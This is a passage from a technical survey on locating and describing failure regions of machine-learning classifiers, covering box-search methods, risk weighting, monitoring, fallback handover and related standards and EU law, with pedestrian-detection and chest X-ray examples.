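| 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Before matching, the network seems to do equally badly on both figures. After matching, the gap for figure 9 almost disappears, while the gap for figure 23 grows. Figure 9 apparently scored low only because it appeared in harder situations. More training images of it would probably not have helped, and the training set already had about as many of it as of figures 4 and 24. Figure 23 had only half as many training examples as figure 26, which may explain its low score.

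The unmatched pedestrians are useful too. When Gannamaneni and colleagues matched figure 9 with the less common figure 8, the network scored 0.51 on the matched pedestrians and 0.39 on the unmatched ones. An engineer looking for the real cause of the failures can start with the unmatched pedestrians.

The study left out pedestrians whom the network missed completely, and these are the failures that matter most for safety. The researchers also appear to have measured performance on the training images, and they give no confidence intervals for the differences.

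Matching can also hide a real effect. Cameras need longer exposures in the dark, which blurs moving objects. If an engineer matches night images with equally blurred day images, the gap may vanish even though darkness caused the blur. Night would still be a good condition for a box, and the matching would only have shown that it causes errors through blur. Similarly, among the simulated pedestrians, a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, so matching on pixel count could hide a weakness on children. The engineer has to decide which attributes are rival explanations and which are steps between the condition and the error, and cannot do so from the data alone.

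Matching also cannot account for an attribute that nobody recorded. Roy and colleagues tested a related method, which changes the features suspected of causing a gap and checks whether the model's predictions change. The method identified the cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong features, it identified the cause in none of 48 cases, and its output did not indicate a problem.

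If the older camera is used only at night, there are no day images to match, and only an experiment can separate the two explanations. An engineer can mount both cameras on one vehicle and drive it by day and by night, or render the same scene twice in a simulator and change only the light. Gannamaneni and colleagues considered the simulator method impractical for a large number of pedestrians, but it is feasible for a single suspicious box. Even at 100 seconds per image, the speed of the slower simulator used with SEDE, 500 pairs would take about 28 hours.

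## Failures that boxes describe badly

A failure region can recur in new data without being shaped like a box. If it runs at an angle to the recorded features, every box either misses most of it or includes many cases that the classifier gets right.

Software testers distinguish three failure patterns, which Huang and colleagues trace to earlier work by Chan and others. In a *block* pattern, the failing inputs fill a compact area. In a *strip* pattern, they form a long, narrow band. In a *point* pattern, they are scattered individually across the input space. According to Chan's group, blocks and strips are more common than points in ordinary programs.

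Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for these patterns in agents that had learned by trial and error. They used eight training algorithms and three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving a car out of a valley. They tested each agent on up to 100,000 starting conditions. Some failures formed blocks near the hardest conditions, such as a high initial speed. Within each task, these blocks appeared in similar places for all the training algorithms. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere. These agents are not classifiers, so the mix of patterns may differ for a classifier's errors.

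Box searches are designed to find blocks. A strip parallel to an axis is even easier to find, because a box with one condition describes it, but a strip at an angle is much harder.

### A strip along the diagonal

Suppose a pedestrian classifier is wrong exactly when the brightness of a person's clothes, $x_1$, and the brightness of the background, $x_2$, differ by less than 0.1. Both range from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally common. The correct cases fill two triangles with legs of 0.9, so the failures take up $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the unit square.

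Now place a square box with sides of length $s$ on the diagonal. If $s$ is at least 0.1, its density is

$$\frac{s^2 - (s - 0.1)^2}{s^2} .$$

The last two columns of the table show what happens if such boxes fill the whole diagonal. Together, the boxes have the same density as a single box.

| Side of box | Density | Coverage of one box | Boxes along the diagonal | Their combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
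| 0.1 | 100% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 16% | 5 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 47% | 2 | 95% |
| 1.0 | 19% | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The condition $-0.1 < x_1 - x_2 < 0.1$ has a density and a coverage of 100%, but no single box has both high density and high coverage.

PRIM would return a box somewhere on the diagonal, but its position would depend on chance. At the start, the 5% of cases along any of the four sides have an error rate of 12.5%, so all four cuts are equally good. If PRIM removes the darkest clothes first, the darkest backgrounds then have an error rate of only 8%, so it removes those next and moves towards the bright end. On another test set it might move the other way. One engineer could end up with "dark clothes on a dark background" and another with "white clothes on a white background". Both boxes would pass a test on held-out data, and neither would show that the problem is contrast.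 The density-coverage curve would not help much either, because it has no corner to show where to stop.

SliceLine can miss the strip. With ten bins per feature, each of the ten squares along the diagonal has an error rate of 100% but holds only 1% of the cases, so it scores −0.9 at $\alpha = 0.95$. Slices with one condition also score below zero, since neither brightness alone has much effect on the error rate, so SliceLine would return an empty list. With five bins per feature, the five diagonal squares would each score +1.6. A diagonal row of boxes is a good sign of a strip, and an engineer who sees one should plot the two features against each other.

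Huang and colleagues measured how a region's angle affects a different kind of search, which starts from one known failure and looks for the edges of the region around it. They simulated regions up to 100 times as long as they were wide. For the thinnest regions, a search in a few fixed directions recovered up to 100% of the region when the region lined up with the axes, but less than 10% in the worst rotated cases. Rotation barely affected a search that kept changing direction.

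### Differences, ratios and unions

The simplest remedy is to add the difference as a feature. A box search can then find the strip as one interval, and the result is easy to understand because the difference has a familiar name, contrast.

Using the ratio of two features can also make a failure region easier to describe with a box. A pedestrian's height in an image is roughly proportional to their real height divided by their distance. If a classifier fails on figures under 30 pixels tall, the failure region is a wedge in real height and distance, because a child drops below 30 pixels at a shorter distance than an adult. A box on real height and distance fits this wedge badly, but "under 30 pixels tall" describes it exactly.

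Adding combined features makes the search much larger. Ten features have 45 pairs, so adding every difference and ratio would raise the number of features from 10 to 100. With ten bins each, the number of boxes with two conditions would grow from 131,220 to about 14.4 million, and the correction for multiple tests would have to grow with it. Most of the new features, such as distance minus illuminance, would also be meaningless. It is better to add a few combinations that have a physical interpretation.

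A union of boxes needs no new features, but it can take many boxes to cover most of a region that one sentence could describe. The ten small squares in the table cover 53% of the strip without including any correct cases. Adding 18 squares with sides of 0.05 in the gaps raises coverage to 76%, and another 36 with sides of 0.025 raise it to 88%, for a total of 64 boxes.

After finding a box, EMA Workbench's *prim* module can keep the cases in it and mark them as no longer of interest, instead of removing them. This discourages overlap, because those cases count against any later box that includes them. If the boxes do overlap, the later box's reported density is too low.

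### Rotating the axes

*Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) derives the combinations from the data. Its method, PCA-PRIM, first runs principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. PRIM then searches for boxes aligned with these new axes.

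PCA-PRIM calculates the directions from the cases of interest, here the errors. This is essential in the contrast example, because the two features are uncorrelated over the whole dataset and only the errors line up along the diagonal. The first component of the errors is proportional to $x_1 + x_2$ and the second to $x_1 - x_2$, so an interval on the second captures the strip. Many users of principal component analysis drop the components with the least variation to simplify the data, which here would discard the only useful axis.

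ter Horst (2025), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, reports that the rotation improved the harmonic mean of coverage and density by 37% on Dalal and colleagues' artificial problems and by 16% on a policy model. But it applies one rotation to the whole dataset, so it cannot fit two strips at different angles, and it doesn't help with a circle or a ring.

*Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (Díaz-Pachón, Dazard and Rao, 2014) describes a more flexible procedure that Dazard and Rao had developed earlier. It divides the space with a decision tree, then rotates each part separately and runs PRIM within it. The rotations are *sparse*, meaning each new axis combines only a few of the original features. This shortens the rules, but the reader has to learn a different set of axes for each part.

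Even a single rotation can produce rules that are hard to use. A condition on 0.6 times distance minus 0.4 times illuminance plus 0.3 times rain has no obvious meaning, and a driver could not tell whether it holds. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports behavioural experiments in which users liked the accuracy and simplicity that rotation brought, but mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. Two brightness levels would meet that condition, but distance and rain would not. EMA Workbench lets users restrict the rotation to named groups of features and leave others out. It can rotate only numeric features, so categorical ones such as weather type have to stay as they are.

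### Oblique rules

An *oblique rule* is a condition on a weighted sum of features, $w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d \le v$. Two such rules are enough to describe the contrast strip. Oblique decision trees use one at each split, and the weights can differ between splits, so in principle the trees can follow a boundary that changes direction.

ter Horst compared six oblique tree algorithms, picked the most robust, HHCART(D), and tested it against PRIM, CART and PCA-PRIM on two artificial shapes. One was a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees and the other a tilted barbell, made of two circles joined by a narrow bar. Both had some noise along their edges. For the barbell, the table gives the tree's results at two depths.

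| Method | Rectangle: coverage / density | Regions | Barbell: coverage / density | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 79% / 80% | 1 | 70% / 96% | 2 |
| CART | 73% / 84% | 3 | 76% / 86% | 4 |
| PCA-PRIM | 87% / 88% | 1 | 69% / 95% | 2 |
| Oblique tree | 80% / 84% | 2 | 88% / 79% or 83% / 83% | 1 or 3 |

PCA-PRIM clearly did best on the rectangle, but it replaces PRIM's two plain ranges with four inequalities that each involve both features. ter Horst attributes its remaining errors to the noisy edges, but some may come from poor alignment, because the fitted weights correspond to a rotation of about 38 degrees instead of 45. The fitted box is almost as wide as it is long, which makes the direction of greatest variation hard to estimate. Rotation did not improve the results on the barbell.

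The oblique tree could have enclosed the rectangle with four straight cuts, but it returned two fragments. HHCART(D) considers only a few directions at each split, six in this case. An exhaustive search over all weights would be far too slow. ter Horst also tried the method on a model of the European Union's energy transition, where its rules turned out to be conditions on one factor written in a more complicated form. These results are evidence against the algorithms tested more than against oblique rules in general. ter Horst suggests trying methods that optimise the whole tree at once and use few features per split.

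### Correlated features and many dimensions

Correlated features cause problems even when the failure region is simple. Night images have low illuminance and long exposure times, so PRIM can restrict either feature with nearly the same result, and chance may determine which. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues note that Friedman and Fisher found that PRIM tends to do poorly when inputs are highly correlated.

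Boxes also fit correlated data loosely. If two features follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, the cases lie in a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. A central square that holds half of them has about one and a half times the area of a rotated rectangle that also holds half. Most of the extra area is in two corners with hardly any cases. An engineer who uses the box to draw conclusions about one of those corners, such as bright scenes with long exposures, would be relying on almost no data.

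If a box's support stays fixed, adding dimensions weakens each condition. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues use the fact that a box with support $\beta$ that restricts $p$ independent features equally spans a share $\beta^{1/p}$ of the cases on each feature. At the original pedestrian box's 6% support, that share is 24% with two features and 75% with ten. Each of the ten conditions would exclude only a quarter of the cases, so none would help much in identifying when the classifier fails. A box that spans half of each of ten features would hold only about ten images out of 10,000.

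Boxes describe rounded failure regions worst. The table is for uniform inputs and failures that fill a ball. It shows the best coverage a cube can have if it contains only failures, and the density of the smallest cube that contains all the failures.

| Dimensions | Coverage of the largest cube inside | Density of the smallest cube outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 79% |
| 3 | 37% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

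In many dimensions, it may be impossible even to determine a failure region's shape. Lin and colleagues left a simulated walking robot out of their analysis of failure patterns because its starting position has 47 dimensions. Testing every combination of just two values per dimension would take $2^{47}$ runs, about 140 trillion.

### Errors with no region around them

Some errors do not form clusters that a box can capture. In the pedestrian data, 320 of the 500 errors lie outside the box. If they are spread evenly over the other 9,400 images, any further box has a true error rate of about 3.4%. A search will then find either nothing or a cluster that arose by chance, even if the errors share a cause that nobody recorded.

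Knowing where failures cluster also reduces the number of tests needed to find one, but this advantage disappears when failures are scattered. On the pole-balancing task, Lin and colleagues' method, which starts with the hardest conditions and otherwise spreads its tests evenly, found the first failure after 63 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing. Only the even spread helps it find isolated failures.

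An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the classifier fail. In a table of named features, the original and altered images have the same distance, illuminance and weather, so any box defined on those features contains either both images or neither, even though the classifier gets one right and the other wrong.

Searching the pixels themselves doesn't help. For example, suppose a classifier multiplies each of 60,000 pixel values by either $+w$ or $-w$, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction shifts the total by $60{,}000\,\varepsilon w$. If the direction is random for each pixel, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only $\sqrt{60{,}000}\,\varepsilon w \approx 245\,\varepsilon w$. If an image would fail after half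 of the worst possible shift, random changes of size $\varepsilon$ will in practice never make it fail, because they would have to shift the total by 122 times the typical amount.

Failures make up almost none of the box of small changes around that image, so ε-ProVe would list the box as safe. The box contains a smaller box made up entirely of failures, in which every pixel changes by at least half of $\varepsilon$ in its harmful direction. But that smaller box has 60,000 conditions and applies to only one image. Real networks are more complex than weighted sums, but many small changes add up in them too, which helps explain why attacks succeed where random noise does not. To look for these failures, an engineer needs a method guided by the classifier's weights, or a verifier that covers every point in the box.

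### When a rough box is good enough

A box can be useful even if it only approximates the failure region. Suppose the light a classifier needs rises smoothly with distance. The true boundary is then a curve, so the box "over 40 metres and under 10 lux" misses some failures at 35 metres and includes some easy images at 41 metres. But its two conditions are still easy to check and dispute.

ter Horst's results support this to some extent. On the barbell, PRIM ignored the connecting bar and returned two plain boxes with a density of 96%, which tells a reader where most of the failures are. ter Horst concludes that practitioners should generally keep using PRIM because people can understand its results. He judged readability himself from the number and form of the rules, however, and did not test it on users. Parker and colleagues did ask experts, who found scenarios written by hand easier to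 understand than those from algorithms, but thought the latter contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs.

How much precision to give up depends on what the box is for. For collecting training images, a box dense with failures is enough, even if it misses part of the region. For deciding where a system may operate, missed failures matter more, so the box should probably be too large rather than too small. This doesn't work for the contrast strip, because the smallest box that contains every failure is the entire square.

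Readers need both coverage and density to judge how well a box fits the failures. In the contrast example, the smallest square in the table has two simple conditions and a density of 100%, but its coverage is only 5%, so nearly all the failures are outside it.

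## From error rate to risk, and what is done about a region

Density and coverage treat every error as equally harmful and every test image as equally typical of real use. To decide which region to deal with first, an engineer also needs to know how often its conditions occur in use and how much harm an error does there. A region's contribution to risk is the product of three numbers,

$$R_B = P(B) \times e_B \times h_B ,$$

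where $P(B)$ is the share of real encounters that fall in box $B$, $e_B$ is the error rate inside it and $h_B$ is the average harm per error there. The European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, defines risk in a similar way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* has the wording).

Suppose the pedestrian box, which contains 6% of the test images, accounts for only 1% of real encounters. In 100 encounters, the box produces $1 \times 30\% = 0.3$ errors, and the other 99 produce $99 \times 3.4\% \approx 3.4$. If all errors are equally harmful, the box contributes 8% of the risk. The table shows how that share changes with the harm per error in the box, relative to an average error elsewhere.

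| Harm per error in the box | Harm from the box, per 100 encounters | Harm from elsewhere | Box's share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.4 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 8% |
| 11 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 49% |
| 20 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 64% |

The box accounts for most of the risk once its errors are more than about 11 times as harmful as the others. A factor of 20 is plausible if most errors elsewhere are false alarms that make the car brake unnecessarily, while those in the box are failures to detect people whom the driver hasn't seen either. But a factor of 0.5 is also plausible, since a vehicle has more time to brake for distant pedestrians, as Gannamaneni and colleagues argue. If the classifier almost always recognises the same person at 25 metres, missing them at 45 metres does little harm.

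To estimate risk from an error rate, an engineer would need sequences of images rather than single labelled images, along with vehicle speeds and braking distances. Accident records could serve as a rough check. The sequences would also help in counting failures, because a camera takes dozens of pictures during one encounter, and ten missed frames in a row may amount to one dangerous failure or none.

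### Searching for harm instead of errors

An engineer can put these weights into the search itself. Each case $i$ gets a harm weight $h_i$, the harm an error on that case would do, and a frequency weight $v_i$, which corrects for how often such cases occur in use. The search then looks for boxes with a high value of

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in B} v_i\, h_i\, e_i}{\sum_{i \in B} v_i} ,$$

the expected harm per encounter. In the example, images inside the box have a frequency weight of $1/6$, because they are six times as common in the test set as on the road, and images outside have a weight of $99/94$. With a harm factor of 20, the expected harm is 6.0 per encounter inside the box and 0.034 outside. The overall average is 0.094, so the box is about 64 times as harmful as the average encounter, although its error rate is only about eight times the average.

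PRIM and SliceLine can both use a non-negative loss in place of the error indicator, so the harm weights need no new algorithm. The frequency weights need a small further change, because the search must also measure the size of a box by the total weight of its cases.

Harm weights make the results noisier. Suppose a box contains 20 false alarms with a weight of 1 and one missed pedestrian with a weight of 20. Half of the total harm comes from a single image. A standard formula for the effective number of observations gives

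$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{40^2}{20 + 400} \approx 3.8 ,$$

so these 21 errors provide about as much evidence on the average harm as four errors of equal weight.

A harm-weighted search can also return a box that is not a failure region. If errors in the dark have a weight of 20, the search will probably return "dark" even if the classifier is just as accurate there as by day. That may still be the right place to reduce risk, but the classifier has no particular weakness there for more night images to fix. The engineer should report the ordinary error rate alongside the harm. To test whether the errors cluster, the engineer can shuffle the error indicators among the rows while leaving each row's harm weight in place.

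Weights alone do not solve the problem of combining misses and false alarms. A classifier might normally miss 5% of pedestrians and report a pedestrian in 5% of empty scenes. In the dark all its scores fall, so it misses 10% of pedestrians but raises no false alarms. If half of the dark images contain a pedestrian, the error rate in the dark is still 5%, and a search on the error indicator finds nothing, even though the classifier misses pedestrians twice as often.

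Two separate searches avoid this, one for misses among images with a pedestrian and one for false alarms among images without. They tend to lead to different remedies. Lowering the classifier's threshold in the dark would reduce the misses but bring back some of the false alarms. In use, nobody knows in advance which scenes contain a pedestrian. If a vehicle slows down whenever a scene falls inside a box found by the search for misses, it will also slow down in scenes without a pedestrian, and the engineer has to count those slowdowns against the remedy.

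### What changes in use

The frequency of a box can change from one month to the next. deVadoss gives a bound on how much this can change a system's overall failure rate. If the failure rate in each context stays the same, then

$$\left|\bar p(\hat q) - \bar p(q^*)\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(\hat q, q^*)\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min}) ,$$

where $\hat q$ is the mix of contexts in the test, $q^*$ is the mix in use, and TV is the share of cases one would have to move between contexts to turn one mix into the other. For the pedestrian classifier, the failure rates differ by 26.6 percentage points, and going from 6% to 1% of cases in the box means moving 5%. The overall error rate can therefore change by at most 1.3 points, and it does fall by that much, from 5.0% to 3.7%. The bound says nothing about a new camera or a dirty lens, which would change the failure rates themselves.

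An operator may also have a reason to choose a flattering mix. deVadoss simulated 500 cases, each with eight contexts, and let the operator declare the mix from which an auditor would draw the test. When the operator shifted the mix fully towards the contexts where the system did well, the system's chance of passing rose from 2% to 48%. Among the 421 cases in which the system's true failure rate exceeded the limit, the chance of a wrongful pass rose from 0.2% to 46%. A large penalty for declaring a mix that differed from later traffic brought wrongful passes back to about 0.2%. The penalty works only if someone other than the operator can observe the traffic.

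Frequency is usually the only one of the three factors in the risk formula that an operator can update without labels. The operator can use a sensor to count how often the light is below 10 lux, but needs the right answers to measure the error rate. For a credit classifier, those answers arrive months later, when customers have repaid or defaulted, and only for the people who got credit. For a driving system, they may never arrive, because nobody labels ordinary journeys.

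Labels from incident reports can be worse than none. If drivers report half of all misses by day but only a tenth of those at night, the ratio of the night-time miss rate to the daytime rate will appear to be a fifth of its true value. Having people label a random sample from inside the box is safer. At an error rate of 30%, 84 labelled encounters give a standard error of 5 percentage points. The vehicles would need about 8,400 encounters to collect that sample, but people would have to label only the 84 inside the box.

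Even with immediate labels, a small deterioration can go unnoticed for a long time. deVadoss simulated 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks in which the failure rate rose from 2% halfway through. When it rose to 20%, a statistical monitor raised the alarm in every stream, after 55 tasks on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor raised the alarm in only 45% of streams, after about 490 tasks on average. If the deterioration affected only a box with 1% of encounters, it would take about 5,500 encounters to get 55 tasks inside the box.

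No search can find a failure region in conditions that are absent from the test data. deVadoss uses an earlier result that if an evaluation misses a region with a share $\rho$ of real use, then in the worst case the resulting decision is at least $\rho/2$ worse than the best possible one, however precise the tests are elsewhere. Intuitively, the operator must decide without evidence whether to use the system there, and either choice may be wrong. An operator can at least log inputs that lie outside the tested range of every feature, or that combine feature values in ways that are rare in the test set, and have people label some of them.

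### Retraining and operating limits

The most common response to a failure region is to collect more training data for it. For example, Fahmy and colleagues improved accuracy on real images by retraining with simulated faces. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider a slice actionable if its description tells developers what data to collect or which existing examples to give more weight. Retraining changes the whole classifier, though, so it can create a new failure region while removing the old one. The engineer therefore has to repeat the search, not just check the old box.

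Where the images contain too little information for any classifier, retraining won't help, and the vehicle needs better headlights or another sensor.

A quicker response is to narrow the operational design domain. If the vehicle stopped operating inside the pedestrian box, it would give up 1% of encounters and, at a harm factor of 20, avoid 64% of the expected harm. Error counts alone would understate this benefit, because only 8% of errors fall inside the box.

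The limit in the rule is rarely the right limit for operation. PRIM places an edge where the cases in the table happen to change, and a light sensor may read 12 lux when the true value is 9. An operator might therefore set the limit at 15 or 20 lux, although this excludes more of the easy scenes. The vehicle also needs a way to stop safely if the light fades during a journey, because detecting that it has crossed the limit protects nobody if it has to keep driving.

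### Handing cases to a person

Restricting a system doesn't make the excluded encounters disappear. Someone or something else has to deal with them, and this *fallback* has its own error rate $e_F$ and a cost $f$ per case. Handing over the cases in a box is worthwhile only if

$$h_B\,(e_B - e_F) > f .$$

Suppose a person would misclassify 10% of the encounters in the pedestrian box and 1% of the others. With the harm factor of 20, each handover in the box prevents an expected $20 \times (0.30 - 0.10) = 4$ units of harm. Each handover elsewhere prevents about 0.024 units. If the attention a person gives each case is worth 0.1 units, only the encounters in the box are worth handing over.

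Incident counts can hide this trade-off. In the simulation where the failure rate jumps to 20%, deVadoss compared keeping the system running after the monitor's alarm with switching to a fallback that fails 1% of the time. Switching reduced failures from 220 to 41 per stream. When the fallback added 0.15 units of loss per task, switching reduced the total loss by 38 units. When it added 0.20 units, switching increased the total loss by about 10, even though it prevented just as many failures. A regulator who counts only the system's failures would see an improvement in both cases. The comparison also depends on the harm per failure, which deVadoss sets to 1. If each failure were 20 times as harmful, switching would reduce the total loss in both cases.

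The person must also have enough time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in just under three seconds, so a driver who has been looking elsewhere cannot take over when a pedestrian appears at that distance. The vehicle would have to hand over earlier, for example as soon as it gets dark. Handing over individual cases is much easier when a decision can wait for hours, as with a loan application or a routine X-ray.

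### Flagging predictions at run time

A box can also serve as a rule that flags a running classifier's predictions for special treatment. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues, 2023) builds such rules from the slices that FreaAI finds by fitting small decision trees to a classifier's errors. One slice usually contains only a small part of the errors, but the often thousands of slices together can cover much of the dataset. An *attention rule* is a union of selected slices that may flag no more than a set share of cases, called the budget.

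The paper's main method treats the choice of slices as a set-cover problem. It repeatedly adds the slice with the highest ratio of newly covered errors to newly covered correct predictions, and stops when the next slice would exceed the budget. The paper illustrates the measures with an invented dataset of 1,000 cases and 50 errors. The number of correct predictions and the last row follow from the paper's numbers.

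| | Budget of 5% | Budget of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 37 | 99 |
| Errors caught | 13 (26%) | 21 (42%) |
| Correct predictions flagged | 24 | 78 |
| Error rate among flagged cases | 35% | 21% |
| Error rate among the rest | 3.8% | 3.2% |

Doubling the budget catches eight more errors and flags 54 more correct predictions. A reviewer can spend some time checking those correct predictions and leave them unchanged, but a fixed replacement answer can make them wrong. If a classifier has only two classes, reversing all 37 flagged predictions would correct 13 and make 24 wrong. Reversal reduces errors only when more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong, so a box with a density of 30% can be an excellent guide for reviewers but useless for automatic correction.

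Ackerman and colleagues trained random forests on four public datasets: census incomes, credit card defaults, scribes of the medieval Avila Bible, and the stability of a simulated electrical grid. Average error rates ranged from 3% for the scribes to 19% for the credit cards. They split each dataset ten times, using 70% of the cases for training, 15% for building the rules and 15% for evaluating them. They tried budgets of up to 20% and compared the set-cover rules with simpler ways of combining slices, flagging the forest's least confident predictions, flagging the classes it got wrong most often, and random selection.

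The overall score combined three measures: how many errors the rules caught across the range of budgets (60% of the weight), how stable this was between splits (20%), and how well it carried over to the evaluation data (20%). Rules built from slices scored best on three of the four datasets, and set cover was the best method overall. On the Avila data, flagging low-confidence predictions did better than set cover. The error rate there was 3%, so each split had only about 100 errors to build rules from.

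The combined score overstates the lead, because its largest component measures errors caught on the same data that produced the rules. On the evaluation data, the gap between slice rules and the other methods in the share of errors caught was smaller. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that the slice rules carried over poorly and may be too specific. These results therefore don't establish that boxes catch new errors better than a simple confidence threshold does.

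Boxes have practical advantages. A reviewer can see why the rule flagged a case, and the rule needs no access to the classifier's internal scores. Unlike a rule that flags the worst classes, it also needs no true labels in use. A box rule may work well with a confidence threshold, since the threshold misses confident mistakes and the box misses isolated ones. Ackerman and colleagues did not test this combination, or what reviewers would do with the flagged cases. A reviewer who sees that 24 of 37 flagged predictions are correct may start approving everything.

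### What standards and law ask

Two international standards for road vehicles address these problems most directly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning hazards that arise although no part is broken, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise a person. Manufacturers are expected to identify the conditions that set off such hazards, called *triggering conditions*, then evaluate the resulting risk and reduce it, if necessary by restricting the function. The standard also covers hazardous scenarios that nobody yet knows about. A box that passes the tests for chance and misleading names is a good candidate for a triggering condition, but the manufacturer still has to show how the classifier's error leads to dangerous behaviour by the vehicle.

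ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses AI in road vehicles. Gannamaneni and colleagues cite it among the standards and studies that stress complete, high-quality data, in most cases judged against the operational design domain. They therefore think a search should use features from that domain, so that its results fit into a safety argument. Neither standard appears to require an automated search for failure regions. Manufacturers can also look for triggering conditions through expert analysis, simulation and test drives.

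The AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13*, in its version of July 2026, requires instructions for use that state the expected accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. When appropriate, the instructions must also state how the system performs on specific groups of people. If a search shows that a high-risk classifier fails in the dark, the provider would have to disclose this as a known circumstance. A provider who never searched might know of fewer such circumstances, but could hardly claim that darkness was unforeseeable. The provider could more easily miss a failure on a combination of four unremarkable features without breaching the rule.

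Providers must also test a high-risk system before they put it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 9* calls for metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined beforehand and suit the system's purpose, but it does not set any numbers. Article 10, as the law firm CMS summarises it, requires data with appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is intended to be used. None of these provisions requires an automated region search, so a provider could choose a few groups by hand and report the error rate for each.

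Checking how a classifier performs on different groups can require sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which European law normally restricts. An existing exception lets some providers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this exception to more providers and to the organisations that use AI systems, which removes one legal obstacle to including such data in a search for failure regions.

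The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products under the safety laws in section A of the Act's Annex I. Cars come under section B, so Articles 9 and 13 do not apply directly to the pedestrian classifier. The EU would have to add similar requirements to its vehicle rules.

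Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after sale, and the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. deVadoss objects that the Act doesn't specify how confident a provider must be in a claimed level of performance or how long the claim remains valid. He proposes that a certificate should give a failure rate for a declared mix of conditions, with a confidence level and an expiry date. Even such a certificate could give the pedestrian classifier's overall error rate of 3.7% and omit its 30% error rate in the dark, unless it also included separate figures for the regions that matter.

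## Whether found regions match the failures that matter

A company can report an error rate for every region its search finds and still leave out the one where somebody gets hurt. The best evidence on how well found regions match dangerous failures comes from medicine and crash investigations, though little of it involves box-shaped regions. In medicine, doctors can judge which errors are serious. Crash investigators start from the harm and work backwards.

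### Weak subsets in X-ray classifiers

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* tried three ways of finding patients on whom an X-ray classifier does badly. In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subsets in advance and labels the test images to match. In *error auditing*, an expert looks through the classifier's mistakes for a pattern. In *algorithmic measurement*, a program clusters the images by the network's internal representation and compares error rates between clusters. None of these methods looks for box-shaped regions. An expert can't list a subset that nobody has thought of, an auditor may overlook a rare pattern, and clustering misses any subset that the network represents much like the rest.

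The study links its gaps of up to 20% to rarity, poor labels, subtle visible signs, and things that merely tend to accompany the disease, which can mislead the classifier.

A hip fracture classifier shows the effect of rarity. It had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures. About seven of the roughly twelve missed fractures were therefore cervical. If fracture type were a column in the table, a single condition on it would give a box with 13% support, about 60% coverage and a lift of nearly 5. But a radiologist had to label the types first, and in deployment nobody knows the type of a fracture the classifier has missed.

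The most dangerous gap was in a classifier for collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had one. The AUC was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the classifier did much worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal. The gap was not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist found it by looking through the missed cases.

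Clustering could also have suggested that the classifier did worse on images without drains. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. But the researchers already knew to look for drains, and the same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal implants were about as common in the high-error cluster (29%) as in the low-error one (26%).

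The size of a gap was a poor guide to its importance. For bone and joint X-rays, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, a larger drop than for collapsed lungs without a drain. According to the study, this drop is unlikely to matter clinically because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. Label errors may also explain some of the drop. Only 60% of the images with degenerative disease were labeled abnormal, so a classifier that correctly flagged the others would have been marked wrong each time. A box search on such data could return a region where the labels are wrong.

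### Fifteen groups in one dataset

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared discovered groups with the ones that auditors usually check. Their classifier detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They ran a simplified version of Domino, the embedding method described earlier, on one set of 22,263 images and then assigned 22,281 test images to the resulting clusters. Each comparison group was a slice defined by one metadata condition, such as age, sex or the angle of the X-ray. Overall, the classifier found 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly cleared 94% of the other images. The second-last row of the table gives the accuracy each kind of group would have if those two rates were the same everywhere.

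| | Discovered clusters | Metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 15 | 17 |
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Share of images with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
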